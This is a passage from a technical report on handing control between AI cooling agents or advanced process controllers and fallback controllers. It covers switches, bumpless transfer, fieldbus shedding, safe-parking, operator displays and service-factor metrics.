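where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is a measure of how much they disagree, and α is a safety factor, which the researchers set to 1. With a limit of 45°F, an average prediction of 44.5°F passes if σ is 0.3, because the total is 44.8. It fails if σ is 0.8, because the total is 45.3. From the combinations that passed, the agent usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions it tried a promising but less certain combination in order to learn from the result.

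### The switch and the ways out

The sequence of operations ran the plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations whenever it was ready, but they had no effect until an operator of the building management system turned on a switch. The building management system also ran its own safety checks and could modify an action before passing it to the equipment.

The agent was disabled automatically if a limit was violated by more than a tolerated amount, or if the agent failed to produce any action because of a software bug or conflicting constraints. The researchers or Trane could also disable it manually if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. In either case, control went back to the sequence of operations. After a manual stop, Trane had to turn the switch on again before the agent could resume. Luo and colleagues don't specify who restored control to the agent after an automatic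 exit.

More parties could therefore stop the agent than could start it. This is sensible when the fallback is a working controller, because an unnecessary stop does little harm beyond wasting some energy.

To measure the savings, the researchers had the agent and the sequence of operations run the plant on alternate days. They discarded the first two hours of data after each handover, because the plant was still responding to the previous controller's decisions. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand. Each trial took about three months. The agent used about 9% less energy than the sequence of operations at one site and 13% less at the other.

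These are good results against a strong baseline, since the conventional rules had been tuned in preparation for the trials. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low demand, when the equipment had spare capacity and there were more ways to run it. However, the figures describe settled operation. The two hours discarded for each daily handover amount to about 8% of the running time, and a plant where the agent kept losing and regaining control would spend much more of its time in these unsettled periods.

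Luo and colleagues discovered some data faults only after noticing that the plant had "kicked out" BCOOLER, so the agent did lose control at times. They don't report how often this happened or give a breakdown by cause, so we can't tell whether exits were weekly or rare, or whether the agent, the sensors or the people watching it caused most of them.

### When the limits were the problem

Some exits occurred because the constraints eliminated every combination of settings the agent could choose during a five-minute cycle. The researchers found sets of constraints that conflicted with one another and worked with Trane to correct them.

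Luo and colleagues don't publish the conflicting limits, so this example is hypothetical. One rule sets a minimum chilled water temperature of 44°F to save energy, and another lowers the maximum on humid days to keep the air dry. If the second rule lowers the maximum to 43°F on a damp afternoon, no setpoint satisfies both. Each rule is reasonable, and the conflict might not appear until months after an engineer entered them. Some limits in the trials were far more complicated. One combined a temperature with six other values, a mix of measurements and settings that the facility manager had chosen and could later change.

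Uncertainty could in principle have the same effect. The agent adds a margin for disagreement among its predictions, so unfamiliar weather would make more combinations fail the test, even if some of them were safe.

Facility managers had never needed to write their limits down in this form. They could recognize a problem when they saw it, but found it much harder to list every problem in advance. The researchers found further mistakes in the constraints by comparing the choices of the agent, BCOOLER, with those of the conventional controller, the sequence of operations. Several times, the conventional controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. The researchers and Trane then relaxed the constraints.

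BCOOLER satisfied the observation constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to that of the conventional sequence of operations. In some periods, both violated limits that the team had set too tightly. A violation can therefore result from a badly set limit instead of a bad controller, and switching to fallback control won't necessarily end it. If the chilled water is at 46°F against a limit of 45°F and the conventional rules also tend to let it reach 46°F, disabling the agent loses the energy savings without cooling the water.

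When both controllers violate the same limit, that is a reason to ask the people who know the building before blaming the agent. The limit may be wrong, but it is also possible that both controllers are performing badly or that the equipment is too small for a hot day. In these trials, Trane's engineers and the facility managers could explain what each limit was for.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) accepts the two trials as field evidence but distinguishes them from a broad, lasting rollout. Rawat is more doubtful about Google's data centers and would want a public primary source before counting that system as reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues partly supply one by describing their core reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one Google used there. The labels "reinforcement learning" and "predictive control" also overlap. *Data Center Cooling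 using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate Google system for temperature and airflow on a server floor as a reinforcement-learning application, despite its title. Under either label, an operator needs to know when the software is in control and what happens when it isn't.

### Cooling agents today

Companies now sell agents like those in the earlier data-center system and Trane trials. Jim Gao, who wrote the 2018 account with Chris Gamble, later co-founded one of these companies, Phaidra. Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024) covers an early installation at a large site in Pennsylvania that makes vaccines and other medicines. For the first month, in 2021, staff reviewed the agent's recommendations and entered them by hand. Four agents, one for each chiller plant, were ready for autonomous control by April 2022,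 and by the end of that year they had been in control an average of 84% of the time.

Merck's operators can return a plant to local control whenever they need to update, change or add equipment. The agents keep receiving data while they are off, so they have a record of what changed. This record is useful because, after maintenance, what an agent has learned about the plant can be out of date. Luo and colleagues note that a chiller becomes more efficient as soon as someone cleans its heat exchanger, and that recalibrating a sensor can abruptly shift its readings. BCOOLER had learned to compensate for a sensor that read 2°F too high relative to another by requesting 47°F to get 45°F. If a technician had corrected that sensor, the same request would have made the water too warm until the agent learned the new relationship.

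Newer agents act much faster. Phaidra (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that controls liquid cooling for AI servers, where thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds. A conventional controller responds only after the coolant warms up, which takes three to five minutes. The agent monitors the power going to the servers and sends new setpoints to the cooling units in under ten seconds. In live tests it reduced temperature overshoot by 75% to 80%, and Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent* reports that spikes fell from 5–6 °C to about 1 °C. The cloud company CoreWeave is now extending the agents across its liquid-cooled data centers. Phaidra also sells an agent for chiller plants that works through the building management system, as BCOOLER did.

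Nobody can review a setpoint change every ten seconds, so safe operation at that speed depends on automatic exits and a switch that operators can use at any time. *Fallback & Manual Override*, from another vendor, ClimaMind, lists concerns that include lost connections, missing data, commands refused by the building system and changed equipment conditions. It leaves the exact thresholds to each site. Luo and colleagues' experience suggests that choosing those thresholds will be a large part of the work.

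### Why operators switch advanced control off

Automatic exits at least have a defined cause. An operator override may be recorded only as a switch from on to off, and the operator could have had almost any reason. The longest experience of this comes from advanced process control, which refineries and chemical plants used long before AI agents. Boder, in *Switching off*, draws on 39 years in industry to explain why operators stop using controllers that presumably worked when engineers installed them. His reasons fall into four rough groups:

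| Group | Boder's reasons | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The controller is wrong | A key limit or model is missing; a model is wrong or out of date; the priorities are wrong; estimates of product quality are poor; the process behaves differently in part of its range; the optimizer pushes towards the wrong limits | Engineers correct and maintain the controller |
| The controller is a poor fit for the job | It is too large to manage easily, or doesn't make the operator's work easier | Engineers divide it into smaller parts or redesign it |
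| The operator lacks training | The operator missed the training, or doesn't recognize that an unfamiliar move is correct | Engineers train every shift |
| The operator prefers manual control | The operator likes to run the unit personally | Engineers demonstrate the benefits |

Operators in the first group have good reasons. Suppose that in a predictive controller's model, opening the tank's steam valve by 1% raises the temperature by 0.5 °C. The plant later halves its feed rate, and the same valve movement now raises the temperature by 1 °C. To correct an error of 2 °C, the controller opens the valve by 4%, twice as much as it should. The temperature overshoots, and an operator who sees this happen several times is right to switch the controller off. Boder notes that commercial controllers tolerate some model error but perform worse as the error grows.

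A missing limit can be harder for an engineer to see. The operators may know that a drain backs up when the product flow gets too high, but the controller has no limit for this, so they have to intervene every time it increases the flow. Boder recommends asking several shift operators during the design how they run the unit by hand, which limits they watch and what they do when they reach one. Luo and colleagues had to consult facility managers in much the same way, and some of the resulting limits still conflicted with one another or proved too tight.

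When one part of a large controller fails, operators tend to switch off the whole controller instead of isolating the fault, so they also lose the parts that were working. Some software lets engineers divide a controller into smaller ones, which would limit the loss to the one with the fault.

Lack of training is often the company's failure, not the operator's. Boder considers it reasonable for operators to switch off something nobody has explained to them. An operator may have missed the training while on leave, or may normally work outside and be covering for a colleague in the control room. Boder suggests that engineers keep a list of every operator they need to train, teach each one at the control panel, and add a classroom day with a simulator if possible.

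The remaining reason is that some operators prefer manual control. Boder compares them to drivers who don't like cruise control, even though on a clear road it can hold 69 mph under a 70 mph limit more accurately than they can. He accepts that a driver should take over in a traffic jam, and an operator during a major disturbance. On a quiet day, he would try to persuade the operator that the controller makes the job easier. This is reasonable, but an operator who can't explain a dislike of the controller may still have noticed a real fault. An engineer should probably rule out the first group of reasons before concluding that the cause is preference.

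The pattern of overrides can help explain why operators switch the controller off. If every shift does so when the feed rate is low, the model is a likely cause. If only one shift does so, in all conditions, training or preference is more likely. Boder gives no figures for how common each reason is, and he relies on his experience as a consultant whose business is advanced control. He says the problem he has seen most often is clamping, in which operators leave the controller on but narrow its limits until it can hardly move anything.

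Some sites prevent this by locking most of the limits, so that operators can change only a few essential ones and switch the controller on or off. Few plants have adopted this policy, and Boder considers it a drawback that good operators lose the freedom to find better ways of running the unit. But when an operator at one of these plants switches the controller off, the engineers have to deal with the underlying problem.

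## How is control handed over without disturbing the process?

The tank's steam valve should not move at the moment an operator takes control of it or gives control back. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. It is easy when the operator takes over, because the controller's last output becomes the operator's starting value. It is harder when the operator gives control back, because the controller's running total of past errors may no longer match the valve position.

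### Why the valve jumps

With the fixed starting value included in the running total I, the output of a proportional-integral controller is

u = K·e + I

where K is the gain and e the error, as before. Suppose that the tank's sensor covers 0 to 100 °C, so an error of 3 °C is 3% of its range, and that the gain is 2. The operator has set the valve to 42% by hand. The tank is at 77 °C and the setpoint is 80 °C, so K·e is 6%. If I happens to be 70% when the operator selects automatic, the first output is 6 + 70 = 76%, and the valve jumps by 34 percentage points.

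A stale total like this can build up if the controller keeps summing the error while the operator controls the valve. With an integral time of nine minutes, an error of 3% adds 6 points every nine minutes, so the total, I, would rise from 36% to 70% in 51 minutes. Endress+Hauser's *ControlCare Application Designer*, an instrument maker's manual for fieldbus controllers, calls this windup and warns that reconnecting the controller can disturb the process dangerously.

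To prevent the jump, the first automatic output must equal the last manual one:

K·e + I = u(manual)

I = u(manual) − K·e = 42 − 2 × 3 = 36%

The valve then starts at 42% and, if the error stays at 3%, opens another 6 points over the next nine minutes. The controller still corrects the temperature, but gradually.

McMillan, in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, says that the ISA's dictionary gives the same formula, but that real controllers need a more complicated version. In general, I has to equal the manual output minus every other contribution to the calculation. One of these is feedforward, which adjusts for a disturbance that the plant can measure before it affects the temperature. If the feedforward signal fails, the PID block described in *Pr 5350*, another fieldbus manual, keeps using the last good value. When the signal recovers, the block changes I to keep the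 output where it was. If the feedforward contribution has risen from 10% to 14% in the meantime, I falls by 4 percentage points.

Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a controller that makes this calculation automatically, so the output starts from the manual value. If the controller has no integral action, the software adjusts the fixed starting value instead and leaves it there. The valve position the operator chose in manual then affects where the temperature settles for as long as the loop stays in automatic.

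The university course notes *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* treat manual control as one case of a wider problem, in which the controller's output differs from what the process receives. This mismatch also occurs when the controller's output is 115% but the valve can open only to 100%. The remedy in the notes is an extra controller input that carries the value actually in use.

### Setpoint tracking

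Some controllers also keep the setpoint equal to the measurement during manual operation. If the operator lets the tank cool to 77 °C, the setpoint becomes 77 °C too, and the error is zero when automatic control resumes. Endress+Hauser and Rosemount offer this as an option.

| | Setpoint kept | Setpoint tracks the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint at the switch | 80 °C | 77 °C |
| Error | 3% | 0% |
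| Running total I | 36% | 42% |
| Valve opening at the switch | 42% | 42% |
| What happens next | The valve opens gradually until the tank reaches 80 °C | The tank stays at 77 °C until somebody enters a new setpoint |

Tracking gives the smoothest handover but overwrites the old setpoint. In Rosemount's block, the setpoint stays at its last tracked value after the return to automatic. The screen then shows the tank temperature at its setpoint, and an alarm on the difference between them stays silent, although the product may need 80 °C. A new shift would have to find the intended temperature in a log or procedure.

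People disagree about whether bumpless transfer includes tracking. Brian Hrankowsky, an engineer at a pharmaceutical company, told McMillan that about 99% of the uses of the term in his plants included it, while the rest required only that the output not jump. McMillan prefers the looser definition. He considers a smooth output essential for every loop and would decide whether to use tracking based on what the process and the operators need.

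McMillan also describes using tracking for speed rather than smoothness. If an automatic sequence raises the setpoint from 77 °C to 80 °C just after the switch, the proportional term immediately opens the valve by 6 points, and the tank warms sooner. This works only if the sudden demand for steam doesn't upset other users of the same supply. The valve's sudden move may worry operators even when it is harmless, so he suggests limiting how fast the valve or the lower controller's setpoint can change.

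Setpoint tracking can surprise engineers in two ways. First, *Transfer from Manual to Automatic*, a controller manual, notes that the process is at the tracked setpoint "regardless of setpoint limits", so if the limits are 75 and 85 °C and the tank has drifted to 70 °C, automatic control could resume with a setpoint of 70 °C. Second, Rosemount's option for tracking in manual mode depends on the *target* mode. The setpoint tracks if the operator selects manual, but it stays at 80 °C if a bad measurement forces the block into manual while the target remains automatic.

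With the retained target option, the setpoint can instead follow the interrupted agent's latest value rather than the measurement. If an engineer has selected both tracking options, Endress+Hauser gives priority to the retained target.

### How two controllers in a cascade agree on a starting point

The tank's temperature and steam-flow controllers need matching values for the flow setpoint before they connect in cascade. If the flow controller is in automatic with a setpoint of 400 kg an hour and the temperature controller last calculated 650, connecting them immediately would make the flow setpoint jump by 250 kg an hour.

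Fieldbus blocks prevent this by exchanging status messages along with their values. Endress+Hauser's procedure works like this on the tank:

| Stage | Steam-flow block (lower) | Temperature block (upper) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Runs in automatic; sends back 400 kg/h with the status "Not Invited" | Stays in initialization manual; its output copies 400 kg/h |
| The operator selects cascade | Stays in automatic; sends back 400 kg/h with "Initialization Request" | Receives the request |
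| The upper block prepares | Waits | Sets its running total so that its output is 400 kg/h; replies "Initialization Acknowledge" |
| The blocks connect | Enters cascade with a setpoint of 400 kg/h; sends a normal status | Begins its normal calculation |

The upper block prepares with the same formula as before. If its output range is 0 to 1,000 kg an hour, 400 kg an hour is 40%. With a gain of 2 and an error of 3%, its running total must be 40 − (2 × 3) = 34%. If the acknowledgment never arrives, the flow block stays in automatic at 400 kg an hour.

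The return path also prevents windup after the blocks have connected. When the steam valve is fully open, the flow block signals over this path that it has reached a limit. The temperature block then stops raising its output but can still lower it.

Engineers can choose whether the lower block sends its setpoint or its measurement back to the upper block. If an operator has closed the valve by hand until the flow is 320 kg an hour, but the setpoint is still 400, the measurement is the better starting point. *Pr 5350* describes a less common case, in which the flow meter has failed and the lower block passes its setpoint straight to the valve. The upper block then initializes to the valve signal, and to the measured flow when normal control resumes. *Pr 5350* warns that not every cascade remains stable when the lower controller is bypassed.

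Initialization can also copy an unwanted value. The handshake makes the upper controller match the equipment, which is a mistake if the equipment has moved only briefly. A forum user describes a pulp mill where part of the process cycles about every 80 seconds and moves a valve each time (mcwv, *Honeywell Experion PKS R430.3, Cascade Loop Initialization*). The upper controller then initializes, and its output might go from 60% to 40%. The user was looking for a way to hold the output through each cycle.

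An AI agent connected through remote cascade needs the same handshake. The host program should read the setpoint the block is using, write that value back, and only then begin to change it. It should also limit how fast it changes the setpoint, because Endress+Hauser's PID block applies its own rate limit only in automatic mode. If the tank is at 80 °C and the agent writes a setpoint of 84 °C, the block can act on the full four-degree change at once.

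### When a supervisory computer stops writing

A block sheds when its host stops writing for longer than a set time limit. This limit should exceed the normal interval between writes by enough to allow for some lost messages. A program that writes every ten seconds might have a limit of 30 seconds. If the limit is too short, the block sheds needlessly, and if it is too long, the block keeps using an old setpoint. Endress+Hauser stores one time limit per device, so several loops in the same device have to share it.

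A bad status also makes the block shed, without waiting for the timer. Engineers can use this to handle an agent that fails while an ordinary program keeps repeating the agent's last setpoint. The program can check the age of the agent's last decision and mark the setpoint as bad once that decision is too old.

There are four possible destinations after a shed:

| Option | Where the block goes |
|---|---|
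| Normal shed | The next permitted mode that does not depend on the host, which may be cascade |
| Shed to automatic | Automatic, using a local setpoint |
| Shed to manual | Manual, with the output open to the operator |
| Shed to retained target | A mode stored in the target field from an earlier request |

Each destination can be set with or without automatic return, which makes eight options. Engineers have to choose one, at least on the valve positioner in *Parameter description*, because its output block cannot enter remote cascade while the setting is still "Uninitialized".

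For the tank, switching to automatic is usually better if the temperature sensor works, because the controller can still respond to a change in feed. Manual makes more sense when the failure also gives reason to doubt the measurement.

Choosing how control returns to the host after a failure is harder. Automatic return suits short network failures. When a failure may have a deeper cause, it is better for an operator to request the return, because they can first check why the host stopped, what has changed since and whether anyone is working on the equipment. But this takes time, and a plant with hundreds of loops may need hundreds of requests after one network fault.

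Even with automatic return, the host regains control only after completing the initialization handshake. The handshake prevents a jump but may not preserve a change the operator made during the outage. Switching the block to manual changes its target mode, so the host can't simply resume. But if the operator only enters a new setpoint of 78 °C, the target mode may still be remote cascade, and the returning host can soon overwrite it.

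A fieldbus parameter called GRANT_DENY can help with handover. The operator gives a host permission to change a block by setting a "Grant" item. When the operator withdraws permission, the block sets a "Denied" item, which the operator can't clear. A returning host can therefore tell that permission was withdrawn, even if it has since been restored. However, the block doesn't enforce these permissions, so the host program has to check them. NI's device also leaves enforcement to the host.

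A sensible compromise would be automatic return after a brief outage in which nobody intervened, and return by an operator in all other cases. The eight standard options don't include this combination, so engineers would have to add it in the host. They should also record each exit separately, because the manuals differ on what happens to the target mode. NI says the no-return options change it, while Endress+Hauser describes a temporary change even with automatic return.

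### When switching controllers is not enough

Sometimes the next controller can't continue from the same point, because equipment has failed or because the current operating point is itself the problem. The plant then needs a planned response, and each of the usual ones depends on an assumption about the process:

| Response | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Hold the last value | The process stays within limits with a fixed output until somebody acts |
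| Move to a preset output | One valve position is safe in all the conditions in which the fault may occur |
| Move to a safe operating point | The plant can reach that point with the equipment that still works, and can return from it later |
| Shut down in an orderly sequence | There is enough time and working equipment to finish the sequence |
| Delay the return to the previous controller | The fallback can run the plant safely for that long |

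Holding the last value works well for a tank whose temperature settles by itself, but badly for a liquid level. If 10 cubic metres an hour flow in and 9.5 flow out, the level keeps rising even though neither valve moves. A tank with two cubic metres of spare room overflows after four hours.

Fieldbus output blocks can hold their last value or move to a preset one when they lose contact with the controller above them. An engineer sets how long the block waits before doing so and how it recovers. A block that went to local override returns to its target mode automatically when the link recovers, whereas a block that went to manual stays there until somebody changes its mode. During the fault, the output block sends the status "Not Invited" to the controller above it, so the cascade has to initialize again before normal control resumes.

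Safe parking is a more ambitious method for handling faults that prevent normal operation but don't require a full shutdown. Gandhi and Mhaskar, in *Safe-Parking of Nonlinear Process Systems*, propose running the plant at a temporary steady point until the repair is complete. They first find the points at which the plant could remain steady with the failed equipment. They then calculate each point's stability region, the set of conditions from which the controller can bring the plant to that point without exceeding the limits of its valves and other actuators. A suitable parking point must have a stability region that includes the plant's condition at the time of the fault, and must itself lie within the stability region of normal operation after the repair.

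Suppose the tank's steam valve sticks at 20% open, which is enough to hold 60 °C but not 80 °C. A temperature of 60 °C passes both tests, because the tank can cool to it and stay there, and the controller can heat the tank back to 80 °C after the repair. A temperature of 30 °C might fail the second test if the liquid becomes too thick to circulate.

In a plant with several units, parking one can affect the others. *Safe-Parking of Networked Process Systems with Recycle Streams* simulates two reactors and a separator, with some material returning to the start. After a fault in the first reactor, a well-chosen parking point kept the downstream units at normal conditions and the product unchanged. After a fault in the second reactor, no such point existed, so the whole plant had to be parked.

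These guarantees depend on an accurate model and good measurements. *Safe-Parking of Nonlinear Process Systems: Handling Uncertainty and Lack of Measurements* develops a version of safe-parking that allows for disturbances and missing measurements, either of which can invalidate the guarantees. Early versions assumed that a failed actuator moves to a known position, so engineers could calculate the parking points in advance. If a valve sticks partway instead, the parking points have to be recalculated.

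Shutting down is the safer choice after some faults. The faults that Vyas and Mercangöz simulate include a drum that leaks 100 kmol of liquid an hour and a reactor heater stuck at full power instead of its normal 61%. Handing the heater to another controller does not help, because the heater no longer responds to any controller. An operator might compensate with other equipment for a while, but would need to stop the plant if that equipment reached its limits. An orderly shutdown of the tank might involve stopping the feed, closing the steam valve, letting the contents cool and then draining them. An interlock is still needed in case a step fails or takes too long.

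A delay before the agent regains control prevents rapid switching. Without one, an agent that loses control above 45°F and regains it as soon as the water falls to 44.9°F could cause a handover every few minutes. Repeated switching can make a process unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Engineers can require the water to stay below 44°F for half an hour before the agent returns. In the commercial cooling trials, the researchers discarded two hours of data after each handover, which suggests that half an hour may be too short for a large building. The delay should apply only to the agent's return, because delaying its removal would leave a failing controller in charge.

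### Why an agent's last setpoints may be unsafe

Bumpless transfer preserves the previous controller's values, but some of them may have been safe only while that controller was running. A fast agent might hold the tank at 84 °C, close to an alarm at 88, because it can reduce the heat within seconds. A slower successor with the same setpoint may let the temperature pass 88 when the feed changes. The agent may also have stopped halfway through a set of changes, having raised the steam flow but not yet the cooling. Or it may have learned to correct for a faulty sensor, as one of the cooling agents did, so its setpoints would have a different effect under the conventional controller.

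The timing of the switch matters as much as its smoothness. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) builds on Simplex, a design that pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simpler safety controller. In every control cycle, a decision module calculates which conditions the plant could reach if the complex controller stayed in control for one more interval. If any of those conditions would be unsafe, before or after a switch, the safety controller takes over immediately.

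The safe region in this design is an ellipsoid, because the danger depends on combinations of variables. As an illustration, let T be the tank's deviation from its normal temperature in °C and p its deviation from normal pressure in bar. The safety controller might be able to recover the tank as long as

(T/10)² + (p/2)² ≤ 1

A tank that is 8 °C too hot and 1 bar too high scores 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89, so the safety controller can still recover it. At 8 °C and 1.5 bar, the score is 1.20, which is outside the recoverable region, even though neither deviation would be dangerous alone. An agent that stayed within separate limits of 10 °C and 2 bar could therefore hand over the tank in a state from which the safety controller can't recover it.

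Simplex guarantees safety only if the safety controller and the decision module both run correctly in every cycle. It also needs a reliable model of the process, which many plants don't have. A simpler precaution is to give the fallback its own tested setpoints and move the process towards them gradually after the switch. If the agent left the tank at 84 °C and the fallback normally uses 80 °C, a ramp of half a degree a minute takes eight minutes. But if the tank is already close to a limit, cutting the steam suddenly is better than a gradual change that takes effect too late.

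## How are control states reported, and what do the figures show?

A change in control authority can appear in five places: the controller's display, an overview screen, the alarm list, the event log and a monthly report. Suppose an AI agent has been choosing the heated tank's temperature setpoint through remote cascade, and its host computer stops writing at 02:14. Thirty seconds later, the temperature block sheds to automatic and keeps the agent's last setpoint of 77 °C. The engineer chose a normal return, so the target mode is still remote cascade. The valve doesn't jump and the tank stays at 77 °C, so an operator can learn of the change only from the control system's displays and records.

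### What the operator can see

The closest view is the faceplate. The international standard *Human machine interfaces for process automation systems* (IEC, 2024) defines it as a display for monitoring or operating a single loop, device or sequence. *ISA 101 HMI Compliance How to*, a guide from the software vendor Tatsoft, gives a typical layout with the measurement, setpoint, output, alarm status and mode, which can be automatic, manual or cascade. An engineer would have to add remote cascade to these modes, or the tank's faceplate would look the same under an AI agent as under an ordinary upper controller. The layout also has room for only one mode. If it shows the actual mode, the operator can't see that the target mode is still remote cascade and that the host may soon take the setpoint back.

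At two in the morning, the operator probably doesn't have this faceplate open. An overview screen may cover hundreds of loops, and labelling the mode of each would clutter it, so some vendors mark only the exceptions. AVEVA's *SA_ModeStatusIndicator* (2024) describes a symbol that shows A, C or M for automatic, cascade or manual, and nothing while the equipment is in a normal mode. Engineers enter the list of normal modes. If they entered only C for the tank, an A appears when the block sheds to automatic. If they entered both A and C, perhaps because the loop often runs in automatic during start-up, the symbol stays blank when the block sheds.

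A blank space can also mean that nobody switched the indicator on. AVEVA's *ControlModeIndicator Wizard option* (2024) lists "False" as the default for the setting that displays the letter. Until an engineer changes that setting, a loop in manual looks the same as a loop in its normal mode.

An ABB manual, *Viewing Abnormal State on MOD Loop Displays*, describes a similar option. If an engineer has enabled the check, the display shows "ABNM" when a loop is off or its modes differ from the design. The system checks the output mode and the setpoint mode separately, which suits the tank example because the controller still calculates the output but the source of the setpoint has changed.

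Vendors can differ this much because the main standard leaves such details to each company. ISA-101 came out in 2015, and Wilkins, in *ISA-101.01, Human Machine Interfaces for Process Automation Systems*, calls it the go-to standard for process displays, especially in North America. IEC derived its 2024 standard from it. In Control Global's *Advice on implementing ANSI/ISA standards for operator interfaces* (2017), the DuPont engineer Bonnie Ramey explains that ISA-101 doesn't specify colors, shapes or tools. It asks a company to find out what its operators need, write its own design philosophy and style guide, and then build the displays. It also describes four levels of display, though not every plant needs all of them. The right-hand column below is one way to apply them to the tank:

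| Level | Purpose | How the mode change could appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of everything one operator is responsible for | The number of loops outside their normal mode rises by one |
| 2 | One unit, with the most common operating tasks | An A appears beside the tank |
| 3 | Detailed tasks, such as start-up and shutdown | The A appears with the current setpoint and its source |
| 4 | Troubleshooting a single piece of equipment | Target mode, actual mode and the time of the host's last message |

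Operators also need to see which controller acts on which valve. Ramey describes a washing process at DuPont where the levels in several tanks determined how the flow was split among them. Engineers replaced a row of faceplates with a diagram of the control connections, so operators could see which tank was most likely to overflow and could redirect the flow. Overflows fell by more than half. This is one engineer's account of one process, but the benefit is plausible because operators no longer had to work out the connections from memory.

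### Alarm or silent event?

IEC's definition of an alarm provides a test for whether the tank's mode change should make a sound. The condition has to be one "requiring a timely response". If the operator doesn't need to do anything soon, the change can appear on the screen and in the log without an alarm. The same change of mode can pass or fail this test depending on the state of the process:

| Event | What the operator needs to do | Suitable treatment |
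|---|---|---|
| The operator switches the loop to manual for a valve test | Nothing; the operator already knows | Indicator and log |
| The host fails, and the tank sheds to automatic at 77 °C | Find out later in the shift why the host stopped | Indicator and log |
| The host fails while the agent is holding the tank at 84 °C, close to a limit | Lower the setpoint within minutes | Alarm |
| A level controller drops to manual on a bad signal while its tank is filling | Take over the valve before the tank overflows | Urgent alarm |
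| The loop is still in manual eight hours after the valve test | Restore automatic control or record why not | Item on the shift handover list |

Most control systems make it easy to give every loop an alarm for an abnormal mode. Desborough and Miller warn that this ease has led engineers to configure too many alarms, which hide the cause of a real incident. One failed host can shed 200 loops at once, and a single alarm for the host would then be more useful than 200 alarms for its loops.

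### What belongs in the log

Most alarms, operator interventions and configuration changes leave an entry in the control system's event log, according to Desborough and Miller. An entry that says only "TC-101 AUTO" would be accurate but not much help the next morning. A more useful entry for the same event might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:30 |
| Controller | Tank temperature |
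| Requested state | Remote cascade, AI agent |
| Actual state | Automatic, setpoint 77 °C |
| Reason | No update from the host for 30 seconds |
| Initiator | The block's timer |
| Condition for return | The host resumes writing and completes the handshake; no operator request needed |

In fieldbus, the target and actual modes supply only part of this information. The logging software has to use the timer and the shed settings to collect the reason, the initiator and the condition for return. It should do so at the time of the event, since an engineer may change those settings later.

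The initiator matters because some companies measure automation by how often operators intervene. Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls*, by the consultant Allan Kern, proposes counting every setpoint, output and mode change operators make at a console. The loops that need the most interventions are candidates for repair or better automation. Kern would also like an industry guideline for interventions per hour, like the one for alarms. Desborough and Miller's operators intervened hundreds of times a shift. If that means 300 times in twelve hours, they made a change every 2.4 minutes on average. The count would mislead if the log attributed the host failure at 02:14 to the operator on duty, or if the agent entered its setpoints in the operator's field.

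A log is more useful alongside the process data. On ISA's blog, the engineer Nicholas Sands recommends software that combines measurements, setpoints and outputs with logged alarms and operator actions. The log might show that operators switched the tank to manual twelve times in a month. The temperature record could show whether the temperature swung before each switch, which would suggest poor tuning, or was steady, which would suggest another reason.

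Another answer on the blog suggests daily reports for control engineers and technicians, daily and weekly reports for process engineers, and mostly monthly reports for managers, who therefore usually see a single night's event only as part of a percentage.

### Service factor

The usual percentage is the service factor. Brian Sullivan, an engineer at Lummus Technology, explains how to calculate it in CEP (2020), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). An engineer exports each controller's mode and status, for example once a minute for a week. Each reading becomes 0 if the controller is in manual or its status is "tracking" or "conditional", and 1 otherwise. The service factor is the average:

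service factor = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

where each s is one of these zeros or ones and N is the number of readings. A week has 10,080 minutes. If the controller spends 1,008 of them in manual, its service factor is 90%, although it has been out of use for almost 17 hours.

The status is needed because an upper controller can stay in automatic while the controller below it is in manual. The upper controller's status is then "tracking", and its output has no effect on the valve. Without the status, an engineer would count the upper controller as fully in service.

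Sullivan rates a controller's service factor as good above 90%, non-optimal from 50% to 90%, and poor below 50%. In his example, three controllers have service factors of 90%, 50% and 20%. He would investigate the one at 20% first, unless the plant needs it only occasionally.

This calculation would miss the night's event on the tank. The temperature block went from remote cascade to automatic, and both count as 1. An engineer who wants to detect the agent's loss of control has to compare the actual mode with the normal one. The two measures can differ widely over a single day:

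| Loop | AIChE service factor | Time in normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tank temperature: the agent sets the setpoint for 15 hours, then the block runs in automatic for 9 | 100% | 62.5% |
| Cooling water: normally automatic, but in manual for 6 hours | 75% | 75% |
| Start-up bypass: in manual all day, as intended | 0% | 100% |

The percentage also depends on which hours are counted. If a unit runs for 20 hours in a day and its controller is on for 18 of them, the controller is on for 75% of the day but 90% of the time it could be useful. A report should specify which figure it gives.

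### Switched on with nothing to move

A predictive controller can have a high service factor and still do very little. Suppose that it adjusts ten variables and was on for 90% of the day, but operators left only three of the variables free to move. With all ten counted equally, it used

0.90 × 3/10 = 0.27

or 27% of its scope. The monthly report would still say 90%. If the three free variables offer only a tenth of the possible benefit, the controller could achieve at most 9%.

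Boder found an extreme case at an oil refinery while looking at a large optimization scheme on a catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Several controllers ran the reactor, the regenerator and a series of distillation columns, and an optimizer above them was supposed to find the most profitable operating point. Somebody had switched the optimizer off quite a while before. He found that it had almost nothing left to optimize, because the operators had gradually clamped most of the high and low limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of the limits on results such as product quality.

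Switching the optimizer back on would therefore have raised its service factor but achieved little. Engineers first had to reopen the limits and find out why the operators had narrowed them.

When an operator clamps several variables, the restrictions multiply. Boder gives the example of a distillation column with two main adjustments, the temperature at the top and the flow to the reboiler, which heats the bottom. Suppose the controller may vary the temperature between 100 and 120 °C and the flow between 30 and 50 tonnes an hour, and an operator narrows these ranges to 109–111 °C and 39–41 tonnes an hour. Each variable keeps a tenth of its range, so the controller can reach only a hundredth of the original combinations. If the best operating point is at 118 °C and 34 tonnes an hour, the controller can't get near it.

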